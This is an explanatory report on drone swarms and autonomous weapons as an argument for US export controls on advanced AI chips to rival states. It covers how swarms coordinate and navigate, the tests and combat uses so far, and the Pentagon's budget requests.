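# Autonomous weapons and drone swarms as a reason to keep advanced AI from rival states

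## What is being withheld from rivals, and why do drones come into it?

A drone is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with nobody aboard. For most of the history of military drones, people have steered them from a distance, but in the past few years software has taken over some of the steering and aiming. Some officials in Washington, some AI companies and a number of analysts argue that the United States should keep advanced AI, and the computer chips used to train it, away from rival states. They say AI would give those states better weapons that fight without human direction, above all large groups of cooperating drones. They are mostly concerned about China, though much of the evidence about how drones spread and what they do in war comes from Russia, Iran and various armed groups.

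A policy of keeping a technology, or the means to make it, from a rival is usually called denial. Its purpose is to stop diffusion, the spread of a technology to new users. A rival can buy the technology, copy it, steal it or invent it independently, and a ban on sales prevents only the first of these.

### Piloted drones, homing drones, autonomous weapons and swarms

The plainest example of a remotely piloted drone is the first-person-view drone used in the war in Ukraine, a small aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera and flies it into the target. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that hitting one target this way takes three to six people. One person flies, another watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to strike. The drone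 depends on a radio link. If the enemy jams the link or a hill blocks it, the drone drifts off course or drops.

A homing drone needs that link only until the operator has picked the target. The operator marks, say, a particular tank on the screen, and software steers the drone toward it for the rest of the flight. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), "fire and forget" missiles are in the same class because a human chooses their targets.

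The software in an autonomous weapon also chooses the targets. The Pentagon's 2023 definition, reported by DefenseScoop (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that a supervisor can override still qualifies if it can attack without human input. Russia's V2U drone is the closest example in service. CSIS calls it fully autonomous, but also concludes that no army has fielded end-to-end autonomy, meaning a drone that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and works out how to strike it. The V2U is perhaps best treated as close to end-to-end autonomy.

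A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and coordinate their actions. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, wrote in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023) that a swarm can range from three drones to thousands and should need little human attention. On 8 January 2026, American troops at Camp Blanding in Florida launched a small swarm of four first-person-view drones at a column of inflatable tanks. One drone guided the other three, and a single operator commanded them over a common communication system, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026).

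People who argue for denial usually have in mind many drones that coordinate and also pick their own targets. These are separate properties, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. In October 2025, by CSIS's figures, Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones, which destroy themselves on their targets, against Ukrainian cities. Drones form a swarm only if they coordinate, so thousands of Shaheds flying separately would be a barrage. A swarm also doesn't have to be autonomous. At Camp Blanding a person gave the commands, and the defense official who described the test did not say whether AI had played any part.

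The Congressional Research Service notes that governments have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons, and this disagreement has some bearing on efforts to keep the technology from rivals. CSIS wants the Pentagon to widen its definition beyond the drone itself to include the software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. That software can run on large computers far from the front, while the program inside a single drone has to run on a small, low-power onboard chip. A policy aimed at large computers therefore affects the coordinating software more directly than the program inside each drone.

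### The things a state can withhold

| Item | What a rival would lose |
|---|---|
| Finished drones | Weapons it could use at once, or take apart and copy |
| Drone parts, such as motors, cameras and onboard processors | The means to build drones of its own in quantity |
| Data-centre chips: high-end processors, such as Nvidia's H200, that companies install in large numbers | The compute, or processing power, to train and run big AI models at home |
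| Chipmaking machines | The ability to manufacture a substitute for those chips |
| Rented computing | The use of the same chips, over a network, in somebody else's data centre |
| Model weights: the numbers an AI model acquires in training | A finished model that it could run and alter on its own machines |
| Access to models | The answers of a model that runs abroad, including answers it could use to train an imitation (a practice called distillation) |

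Finished drones and their parts are ordinary subjects of arms control. The newer argument is about the other five, which current practice treats unevenly. Chips and chipmaking machines have been the main target of American rules since 2022. Restrictions on rented computing are looser. Bresnick (2026) points out in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, train their models on advanced American chips in third countries. Withholding weights is partly a matter of preventing theft, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* Amodei asks that developers of advanced models meet strong security standards to protect them. The weights of open-weight models can't be withheld, because their developers publish them for anyone to download.

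### Export controls and the dual-use problem

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending an item, or access to it, abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls. BIS describes each item in technical terms on a control list and specifies which destinations require a licence. A company that wants to ship there applies, and officials decide under a stated policy. For most applications to send the chips on the 2022 list to China, that policy was a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would refuse a licence unless the applicant showed good reason to grant it. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that face extra restrictions. It can control certain goods made in foreign factories and some kinds of help that Americans give abroad.

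Controls are hardest to apply to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A machine that makes chips for medical equipment can also make chips for missiles. Earlier American controls on helping foreign weapons programmes generally applied only when the person helping knew where the help would end up. BIS argued in 2022 that China had made this test much less useful through military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of removing barriers between civilian industry and the defence sector. BIS therefore required a licence for help with the most advanced chipmaking even when the American supplier cannot tell what the chips are for.

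Critics find this diagnosis weak. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, calls military-civil fusion a vague policy and observes that every military draws on civilian technology. That is a fair point about whether China is unusual, but it does less to answer the practical worry, since civilian goods would still reach the Chinese military even if all armed forces did the same. Triolo's objection to where BIS drew the line is stronger. For logic chips, which do calculations, the 2022 threshold covered factories making designs of 16 or 14 nanometres and below, where smaller generally means more advanced. Leading manufacturers were by then producing at 7 and 5 nanometres, and the industry keeps advancing past the fixed threshold that a control list needs.

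### What the 2022 rule was for

The policy officially began with the rule that took effect in stages from 7 October 2022. The stated aim in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) is "restricting the PRC's access to advanced computing for its military modernization", where PRC stands for the People's Republic of China. The same passage also covers nuclear weapons development, intelligence collection and surveillance.

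Drones play little part in this reasoning. BIS did write that China was using advanced computing to improve its "autonomous military systems", but its examples were electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote more broadly that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve both the design and the use of advanced weapons. That description reasonably covers drone swarms, but they are one application of an earlier, general argument about military computing. BIS has since revised the rules several times, and Washington has recently loosened some of them.

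### Who takes part in the argument

The American government both writes the controls and builds the weapons in question. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that will bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. It is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo reported by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

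Planners in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describe a third phase of modernization that they call "intelligentization", in which AI enables autonomous operations and shortens the time between finding a target and striking it. Drone swarms are one part of this, and possibly not the largest. Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that PLA purchasing documents include requests for swarms that can coordinate attacks, along with a great deal unrelated to drones. The PLA also wants software to sort battlefield data and advise commanders, partly, Bresnick suggests, to make up for an inexperienced officer corps.

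AI companies have taken opposite positions. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, favours controls on chip exports and has warned of a "swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones", in a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). He is worried about more than a war with China. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* says a government could turn an automated drone army on its own citizens, because drones might obey an unlawful order that soldiers might refuse. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, has said repeatedly that the Chinese military is not interested in the company's products. Both men have commercial interests in the matter, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell to them.

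Bresnick argues for stricter controls and better enforcement. Paul Triolo, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis and a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks the controls have expanded beyond their purpose. The phrase in his title comes from the Biden administration, which promised a "small yard" of protected technologies behind a "high fence". He argues that the range of protected technologies became enormous.

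### The argument as a chain of claims

Put in order, the case for denial on account of autonomous weapons needs four things to be true:

1. Autonomy will matter greatly in war.
2. The rival's autonomy depends on things that the United States and its allies control.
3. Withholding those things works for long enough to matter.
4. The costs of withholding are smaller than the gains.

The claims build on one another, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gives the first claim an 80% chance, and each later one an 80% chance if those before it hold, should give the whole argument about a 41% chance. That figure is a little low, since a partial delay may be worth something. Even if the argument fails, chip controls might still be justified by concerns about nuclear weapons design or surveillance, or by the idea, which Triolo attributes to some officials, that the first country to build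 superintelligent AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

For the first claim, supporters can point to Ukraine, where drones now carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS. But people still guide most of these drones for at least part of the flight, so the figure is better evidence for the value of drones than for the value of autonomy. Pentagon spending plans suggest that it believes the claim. Its office for buying autonomous systems began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion. Triolo counters that no military has yet gained a decisive new capability from generative AI, the kind of model behind chatbots. Both views could be right, because a drone can recognise a tank without generative AI.

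The second claim depends on that distinction. Bresnick says that combining sensor feeds and running large language models takes advanced chips, and that the PLA can benefit from American chips by obtaining them through middlemen or by adopting models that Chinese companies trained on them. But Bresnick concedes that several military uses of AI, especially computer vision, do not necessarily need such chips. A shortage of data-centre chips may therefore do little to hinder a swarm that relies mostly on vision and short-range radio.

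The two sides are closer on the third claim than they sound. The trade outlet DroneXL (2026) presents the American lead in compute as the only structural brake on how fast China can scale up AI-directed swarms. Bresnick more modestly calls export controls a "delaying tactic" that smugglers already get around. A delay is useful only if the United States uses it, for example to build defences, so its value depends on how long it lasts compared with how long that work takes.

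The fourth claim has had the least official attention. Triolo says that nobody carried out a cost-benefit analysis for the October 2022 controls, and counts Chinese retaliation among their harms. In April 2025 Beijing began to require licences for exports of seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them, which American missile guidance systems need. Bresnick replies to a different objection, that controls push China to make its own chips. Bresnick argues that Beijing decided to do this more than a decade ago and will continue whether or not Washington sells.

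## How does a drone swarm work?

Whether a shortage of advanced chips would hold back a rival's swarms depends on what their software has to do. Each drone has to recognise what its camera sees and work out where it is. The drones then have to share information and divide the work, usually with a person supervising. Engineers solved some of these problems long ago with methods that run on a laptop, but others are still hard.

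### Recognition

A detection program marks the objects that matter in the images from a drone's camera, such as a person or a vehicle. The program is normally a neural network, software that learns from many labelled pictures. Developers train the network beforehand on bigger computers. The drone carries only the finished network, which takes far less computing to run than to train.

*The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, traces practical onboard object recognition to 2015. That year, researchers published You Only Look Once, a method that more than doubled the speed of object detection, and Nvidia released the TX1, a small computer on a chip that could run such software in flight. Earlier swarm experiments had relied on a computer on the ground.

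Onboard recognition is most useful when somebody jams the radio link. In Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, pilots flew the drones remotely, and software trained on pictures of the bombers took over if the signal failed. But such software tends to recognise only the sorts of things in its training pictures. A rescue drone trained on photographs of hikers standing in sunlight could easily miss somebody lying half under snow.

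### Navigation without satellites

Most drones get their position from satellite signals. These are faint at ground level, so a nearby transmitter can jam them, and the drone then has to estimate its movement from its own sensors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Decision-Making for Cooperative UAVs* (2025) describes the common methods. Visual odometry tracks how features shift from one camera frame to the next, and it is less accurate in poor light or over featureless ground. Inertial navigation adds up readings from accelerometers and gyroscopes, so their errors add up too, and the estimated position drifts from the true one.

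Drift from inertial sensors grows quickly. A constant acceleration error *a* produces a position error of ½*at*² after *t* seconds. If the error is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the drone is 18 metres off after one minute and 1.8 kilometres off after ten. The drone therefore has to combine several sensors or check its position estimate against a map.

Navigating without satellite signals was still difficult in 2025. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) describes a competition in which nine European teams attempted it. Only three flew more than 100 metres autonomously, and two of those drifted so badly that they reached at most two waypoints. Some teams matched their camera view to satellite photographs, but this was highly unreliable at low altitude. The winning system corrected its position using the shape of the terrain,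 which worked only where the surroundings had enough features.

Flying in a group helps drones navigate a little. Drones that measure their positions relative to one another depend less on global coordinates or a central map, as *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026) notes. But if they all drift the same way, they will stay in formation and still arrive at the wrong place.

### Radio links

If every drone in a group of *n* communicates directly with every other, each has *n* − 1 partners. Each link joins two drones, so the group needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links. Three drones need 3 links, ten need 45, 100 need 4,950 and 1,000 need 499,500. All these links share a limited band of radio frequencies, so once the group is large enough, messages start to collide or queue.

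To limit the number of links, each drone usually communicates with only a few neighbours. In the design in *Distributed Continuous Aerial Surveillance by UAS Swarms Under Formal Mission Specifications* (2026), each worker drone receives messages from exactly three others. A hundred such drones need 300 one-way links, compared with 9,900 if every drone sent messages to every other, and doubling the number of drones only doubles the number of links. Information can still reach the whole swarm if drones relay it, an arrangement called a mesh network, but it takes longer to arrive, and in the meantime different drones act on different information.

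Some coordination needs hardly any messages. In 1987 the computer graphics researcher Craig Reynolds described simulated birds, or "boids", that flock convincingly by following three rules: stay close to the others, don't bump into them, and match their speed. Each boid reacts only to what is around it. According to Scientific American, most experimental swarms are based on this method. It keeps a group together but doesn't determine where the group should go or what each member should do on arrival.

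### Central, leader-follower and decentralised control

Under central control, one computer collects every drone's reports and sends back orders. Because it has all the information, it can look for the best plan for the whole group, but all the traffic has to pass through it. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review of very small drones, reports that the delay under central control grows in proportion to the number of drones. *Bio-inspired Integrated Networking and Control for Large-Scale Swarm* (2025) describes the delay as severe once a swarm reaches hundreds or thousands of drones.

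Drone light shows avoid this problem because people program all the movements in advance. RUSI points out that some popular ideas of Chinese swarms come from these shows. The shows are good evidence that a company can fly many drones at once, but not that the drones can respond to anything.

In leader-follower control, one drone sets the course and the others hold positions relative to it by fixed rules. *UAVs Meet LLMs*, a 2025 survey, classifies this as a form of central control. The method can adapt to formations of different sizes, but the leader is a weak point, so some designs use several leaders.

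Under decentralised control, each drone runs its own copy of the decision program, using its own sensors and whatever its neighbours send. (*UAVs Meet LLMs* reserves the word for drones that don't need to communicate and calls the others "distributed", but much of the research on dividing tasks uses "decentralised" for both.)

| Control | When jamming cuts the links | When drones are destroyed |
|---|---|---|
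| Central | Drones that lose contact get no new orders, and can only finish the last one, wait or go home | The controller can reassign a lost drone's work, but losing the controller ends the coordination |
| Leader-follower | Followers lose their reference point unless they can see the leader | Losing a follower leaves a gap, and losing the leader stalls the group until another drone takes over |
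| Decentralised | Drones carry on with the information they have, but may duplicate or miss tasks | The others can take over the work once they notice the loss |

Real systems often mix these. *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes small Ukrainian swarms in which a human operator sets the target and can transmit only once a minute, while software on the drones determines when each one acts.

### An auction among three rescue drones

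Drones in a decentralised group must divide tasks without a central controller. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes one well-known method, in which vehicles bid for tasks. A bid is a number that one program sends to another, such as the time a drone would need to do the task.

Suppose three drones have to search three areas for a missing walker. The table gives the minutes each drone would need to reach and survey each area.

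| Drone | Riverbank | Woods | Quarry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 10 |

Each drone keeps a list of the lowest bid it has received for each area. It bids on the area that is quickest for it, skipping any where it can't beat the listed bid, and then compares lists with its neighbours. If it has been outbid, it chooses again.

1. A bids 4 for the riverbank, B bids 5 for the riverbank and C bids 8 for the woods. When they compare lists, A keeps the riverbank, C keeps the woods and B has nothing.
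2. B can't beat 4 for the riverbank, but its 6 for the woods beats C's 8. B takes the woods and C has nothing.
3. C can't beat either of the standing bids, so it takes the quarry at 10. Nobody is outbid, and the auction ends.

The three surveys take 20 minutes of flying in total, and the last ends at minute 10. None of the six ways to give each drone one area has a lower total.

That result was partly luck. If B needed 9 minutes for the woods instead of 6, it would lose them to C and end up with the quarry at 11 minutes, bringing the total to 23. A central planner could get the total down to 22 by sending A to the woods, B to the riverbank and C to the quarry. The auction misses this plan because A keeps its quickest area even when switching would lower the total. Choi and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the scoring, their auctions always reach an assignment without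 conflicts, and that there is a limit to how bad the result can be.

If B crashes just after take-off in the example from the original table, A and C stop receiving its status messages. After a set period of silence, their programs delete its bid, which reopens the woods to bidding. A and C then bid the extra time they would need to add the woods to their routes. If this is 8 minutes for A after the riverbank and 9 for C after the quarry, A wins and finishes at minute 12, so losing a third of the group delays the search by two minutes. If B had been carrying a central controller, A and C would have finished their own areas, but neither would have searched the woods.

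For a drone to hold several tasks, the swarm needs the more general version of the method, the "bundle" auction. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes this auction as still a widely adopted baseline, but criticises it for treating tasks as independent when neighbouring ones are often best done together.

### When messages go missing

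Drone A can't tell from B's silence alone whether B is disabled or just out of contact. If jamming had only cut off B's radio, B would still be searching the woods when A arrived to search them too.

In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) simulated four robots that had to visit ten known targets, and compared six ways of dividing the work to measure the effect of lost messages. In one test, the robots stayed still while they tried to agree on a complete plan and stick to it. A descendant of the bundle auction succeeded in 98 of 100 trials with perfect radio, and in 9 when half the messages were lost.

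Two other methods succeeded in all 100 trials even then. In one of them, each robot calculates the best assignment for the whole team and carries out its own part. If all the robots start with the same information, as they did in this test, they reach the same answer without sending any bids. Lost messages therefore could not have hurt this method, and its perfect score is little evidence of how well it would work on a mission where the facts keep changing. In simulations where the robots moved and could miss reports of finished work, it averaged about 1.7 unnecessary visits per ten-target mission when communication was poor.

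These were simple simulations on an empty grid, and nobody was trying to destroy the robots. But they give some idea of how much computing is needed. None of the six methods uses machine learning, and Lott and Honary ran everything on a laptop, where the calculate-it-yourself method took about five thousandths of a second to plan for ten targets.

They also found that adding more robots soon stops shortening the task. With ten targets, the time to finish levelled off at about four robots in the smallest area and somewhere between nine and fourteen in the largest.

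### Operator attention

A swarm can also become too large for one person to supervise. In 2019 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, reported that military drones normally needed at least one operator each, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on supervising complex systems. Researchers call the number of robots one person can manage the "fan-out". *FleetScape* (2026) explains that they estimate it from how long a drone can work on its own and how long each interaction with it takes. If a drone can do five minutes of useful work after thirty seconds of attention, one person can manage about ten.

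The maximum number of drones one person can supervise depends heavily on the task and the interface. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people short clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and asked which colour of drone had vanished. After a small drop in the number of drones, people tended to report a higher workload than if the swarm had been the smaller size all along. Several described relief when the number fell, but some of the strain of following the larger swarm seemed to linger. The task was artificial, though, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most monitoring, leaving the operator to assign work and deal with surprises.

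The main way to let one person control more drones is to have them command the group instead of each drone. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied DARPA exercises in which a commander picked a "play", as a quarterback does, and software worked out what each vehicle should do. According to Oregon State University, the commanders' estimated workload with more than 100 vehicles often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and they completed their missions.

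"One person" somewhat understates the human involvement. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by a team in the same DARPA programme, lists five human roles behind its swarm, including an operator who turned the commander's plan into tactics and an engineer who investigated faults.

Plays also don't help much with decisions that a person must make one at a time. If 100 rescue drones each report a possible survivor every ten minutes, the supervisor gets ten reports a minute and has six seconds for each. An officer who has to approve every strike faces the same problem, which is probably one reason armies are interested in weapons that don't need approval.

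### What machine learning and language models add

Flocking rules and auctions are older than the current boom in AI. Machine learning contributes most clearly to recognition, since nobody has managed to write by hand the rules for spotting a person in a photograph. It can also help drones adapt through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, usually in simulation. Researchers have used this method to train cooperating drones for search and rescue. It may produce useful responses that programmers didn't think of, but the results are harder to predict than those of a fixed rule.

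Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might take over some of the operator's work. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes an operator manually directing drones to search one building. The operator has to find the building's coordinates, plan routes for two drones, switch on their thermal cameras, position a third drone as a radio relay and then keep watching all three. A language model would turn a plain-language request into those tasks.

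The Pentagon wants something similar. The Defense Innovation Unit offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's spoken or written intent into instructions for machines, according to its *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google advanced in the contest but withdrew in February 2026 after an internal ethics review.

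Most of these designs keep the language model away from the flight controls. In *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, Krishnan and Ting (2026) propose using one model to translate the order into commands, a second to match a phrase such as "the red sedan" to an object in the video, and a planner to then give each drone its own destination. They have not tested the proposal. Keeping the parts separate lets an operator tell which one made a mistake. Speed is another reason for the separation. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that restricting a model to a small command language cuts its response time to under half a second. That is fast enough to change a plan, but a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers up to ten metres in that time.

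Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, tested the translation step with synthetic voices in 11 accents. A small model on a local computer had to turn each spoken order into one of 13 actions for a particular drone or team. It got both the action and the recipient right 70% of the time in clean audio and 63% in noise, even with a step that corrected errors such as "drone too" for "drone two". Some orders left out the recipient, which made the test harder, but the system is still too unreliable to use unchecked. The design always asks for confirmation of critical orders, such as aborting a mission. It also asks when the model reports low confidence, but this catches errors only if the model's confidence is low when it is wrong.

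In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) had six language models each direct ten simulated drones from take-off to landing, with ten attempts at each mission. When the drones had to survey an area and the models could use a conventional planning program, GLM 4.7 succeeded 100% of the time and GPT 5.2 succeeded 20% of the time. Only the smallest model did worse. GPT 5.2 often got the drones into position but then failed to land them all and switch them off. Flying in a star formation was harder, and the best model, GPT 5.2, succeeded 60% of the time.

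All six models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but the difference between large and small models is still informative. Ameri and colleagues had partial success with a small model that only had to interpret single orders, while the smallest model in the Bologna tests, with 8 billion parameters, rarely completed a whole mission. The most reliable model overall, GLM 4.7, came from a Chinese developer.

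## How far have swarms got in tests and in war?

Simulations like these leave out enemy fire and much of what goes wrong with real aircraft, so tests with real drones and reports from wars give a better idea of how far swarms have got. The swarms used in combat so far have been small, and the best-documented are Ukrainian groups that usually have three drones. Most of the bigger attacks that people call swarms were either mass launches of drones that didn't coordinate or raids by drones that could each finish an attack alone.

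### American and European tests

In October 2016 the Pentagon released about 100 small fixed-wing drones, called Perdix, over China Lake in California. According to the official account, relayed by the trade site GovConWire, they made decisions collectively, adapted their formation in flight and were "self-healing", which presumably means the others adjusted when one dropped out. These abilities all concern flying rather than attacking. The drones used Nvidia's TX1 chip, made with a generation of manufacturing technology that RUSI now describes as mature.

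The test did at least show that some experts had been too pessimistic. RUSI cites a 2007 study that predicted nobody would reliably control more than five vehicles at once, even with perfect autonomy. RUSI says 100 is possible today.

Several later American tests used fewer drones and gave them harder tasks. In 2021 the Air Force tested four small guided bombs in its Golden Horde programme. According to Scientific American, the bombs communicated after release to divide up the targets. The Air Force rehearsed the tactics in a simulator that had a digital copy of every weapon.

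The Camp Blanding test in January 2026 put live explosives on small, cheap drones. Two accounts of the test differ on the date and the number of drones. The official account, reported by DefenseScoop, describes four drones on 8 January. Auterion, which supplied the software, describes three drones hitting three separate targets on 13 January, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (2026). These may be two runs at the same event, or one run recorded incorrectly in one of the accounts. Both accounts describe a single operator.

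According to Auterion, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes. The software then navigated, held the formation, kept the drones from colliding and guided each one onto its target. If that is right, a person chose what to attack, so the drones coordinated but were not autonomous weapons.

Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, said afterwards that "the one-pilot, one-drone model is obsolete". This seems premature. The test showed that one person can deliver three warheads at nearly the same moment, but the targets were inflatable tanks and neither account mentions any jamming. Auterion also has a commercial interest in the claim, because it sells drone software.

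The same software has flown larger groups. In Munich in December 2025 it coordinated ten drones from three manufacturers. Two fixed-wing aircraft scouted and eight first-person-view drones attacked. It also controlled 20 drones during a US Army exercise in Hawaii. Meier says it can scale to hundreds, far more than the 20 in Hawaii.

Reports of two American tests appeared in November 2026. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) describes a live-fire demonstration that combined coordinated drone strikes with uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missiles. The test is hard to classify because "coordinated" might mean that the drones shared information, or only that soldiers timed the strikes well.

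In the other, clearer test, Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets intended to fight alongside piloted ones, flew in formation for the first time and practised long-range air combat (Stassis, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, 2026). Hivemind, a program from Shield AI, made this possible. But these aircraft are far bigger and more expensive than quadcopters, so their success is weak evidence of how large numbers of cheap drones would perform.

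European companies have shown less. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a video of ten quadcopters taking off in formation and sending back pictures of snowy forest. Drones on pre-programmed routes could have done the same. The French company Thales has begun flight trials of a system that it hopes will let one operator control a group of cooperating drones, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*.

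### Replicator and the $54.6 billion request

Equipping an army takes thousands of drones, whereas a test needs only a handful and a hand-picked crew. The Pentagon's first attempt to buy drones by the thousand, a programme called Replicator, went badly. The Biden administration announced it in 2023 to acquire cheap, expendable drones, mainly for a possible war in the Pacific.

Puresource News, a little-known news site, reports that Replicator had stalled by 2025, that members of Congress had criticised its lack of progress, and that the Pentagon dissolved it late that year. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) uses milder wording, saying that a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, "essentially absorbed" the programme. Replicator's main purpose was to buy drones in quantity, so its troubles are better evidence about American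 procurement than about whether swarms work.

The Pentagon's own documents support the reported rise in this office's budget, from $225.9 million in 2026 to a requested $54.6 billion in 2027, but the larger figure gives an exaggerated idea of how much would go to swarms. Only $1 billion of it is in the regular budget. The remaining $53.6 billion matches an item called "Drone Dominance" in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which divides it as follows. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

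| Purpose | Request ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles | 16.9 | 31% |
| Defending against other people's drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Logistics, such as leased sites and modular containers | 13.5 | 25% |
| "Collaborative autonomy": software and interfaces that let machines work together | 4.5 | 8% |
| Personnel, training and exercises | 4.3 | 8% |

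The part closest to swarming is therefore $4.5 billion, still about 20 times the office's entire budget for 2026, so the Pentagon takes coordination seriously. The same document includes a request for another $46 billion for government-owned AI computing, including a central facility for training models. This request is separate from the one for drones, so it isn't evidence that swarms need big data centres, though the Pentagon evidently expects to need such centres.

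The $53.6 billion is in doubt because it depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by simple majority. The Congressional Research Service notes that this is the second year in a row that the administration's defense request has assumed such a bill.

Mitch McConnell, the Republican chair of the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, thinks Congress should fund the military's needs through regular appropriations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*. Smith's *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon was prepared to consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its drone spending if the bill failed.

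By October, Congress had not passed the reconciliation bill through which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was seeking $50 billion (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). Start-up money for the Autonomous Warfare Command depended on the same bill (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*). Breaking Defense had pointed out in April that Democratic gains in the midterm elections would make later reconciliation bills less likely to pass. Democrats then won both houses, so the increase requested for 2027 may happen only once, if at all.

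Little public information exists about what the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has achieved, and DefenseScoop (2026) describes officials as tight-lipped. The best evidence may eventually come from the swarm-control contest that the group runs with the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit. Companies go through increasingly difficult rounds and must leave if they fail one.

The Pentagon announced on 19 November 2026 that the programme had advanced, but it will publish the results only when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The announcement names no winner and gives no drone count or success rate.

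### Mass launches

In June 2025 Iran launched more than 100 drones at Israel, about 1,700 kilometres away. According to Scientific American, the crews loaded a route into each Shahed-136 before launch. After that, a Shahed generally can't send information back, receive a new route or respond to its surroundings. Fighter jets, Israel's Iron Dome system and an American destroyer shot the drones down.

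Iran could do this because Shaheds are cheap. One costs $20,000 to $50,000, while a missile with similar range can cost more than $1 million. A hundred Shaheds cost about as much as two to five of those missiles, and defenders have to deal with all hundred even if the drones don't coordinate with each other.

People still call such attacks swarms. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, writes that drone swarms have been "playing out" in Ukraine and in conflicts around the Middle East, with a link to coverage of the 2026 Iran war. The article doesn't describe any drones coordinating, so "swarm" might mean only that there were many of them.

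Russia's salvos against Ukraine are much larger in total, but RUSI reports signs that Russia gets less out of its drones when it launches hundreds together than when it launches fewer, and links this to a lack of planning software. If so, better coordination would help Russia most in its large attacks, which now lack it. Some Russian Shaheds reportedly carry communication equipment, which they would need to coordinate but which could equally be there just to send video back.

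### Drones that finish an attack alone

Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian bomber bases, Operation Spiderweb, used 117 quadcopters. RUSI describes the raid as "swarm-like" and the drones as partially autonomous. Neither RUSI nor Scientific American gives a figure for how often the onboard software had to take over from the pilots.

Ukraine's security service says the drones hit 41 aircraft, while by conservative counts they destroyed at least a dozen bombers. That is roughly three to ten drones per aircraft, an excellent exchange for Ukraine. But much of this success probably came from smuggling the drones to the edge of the air bases in wooden sheds on trucks, driven by hired drivers who did not know what they were carrying.

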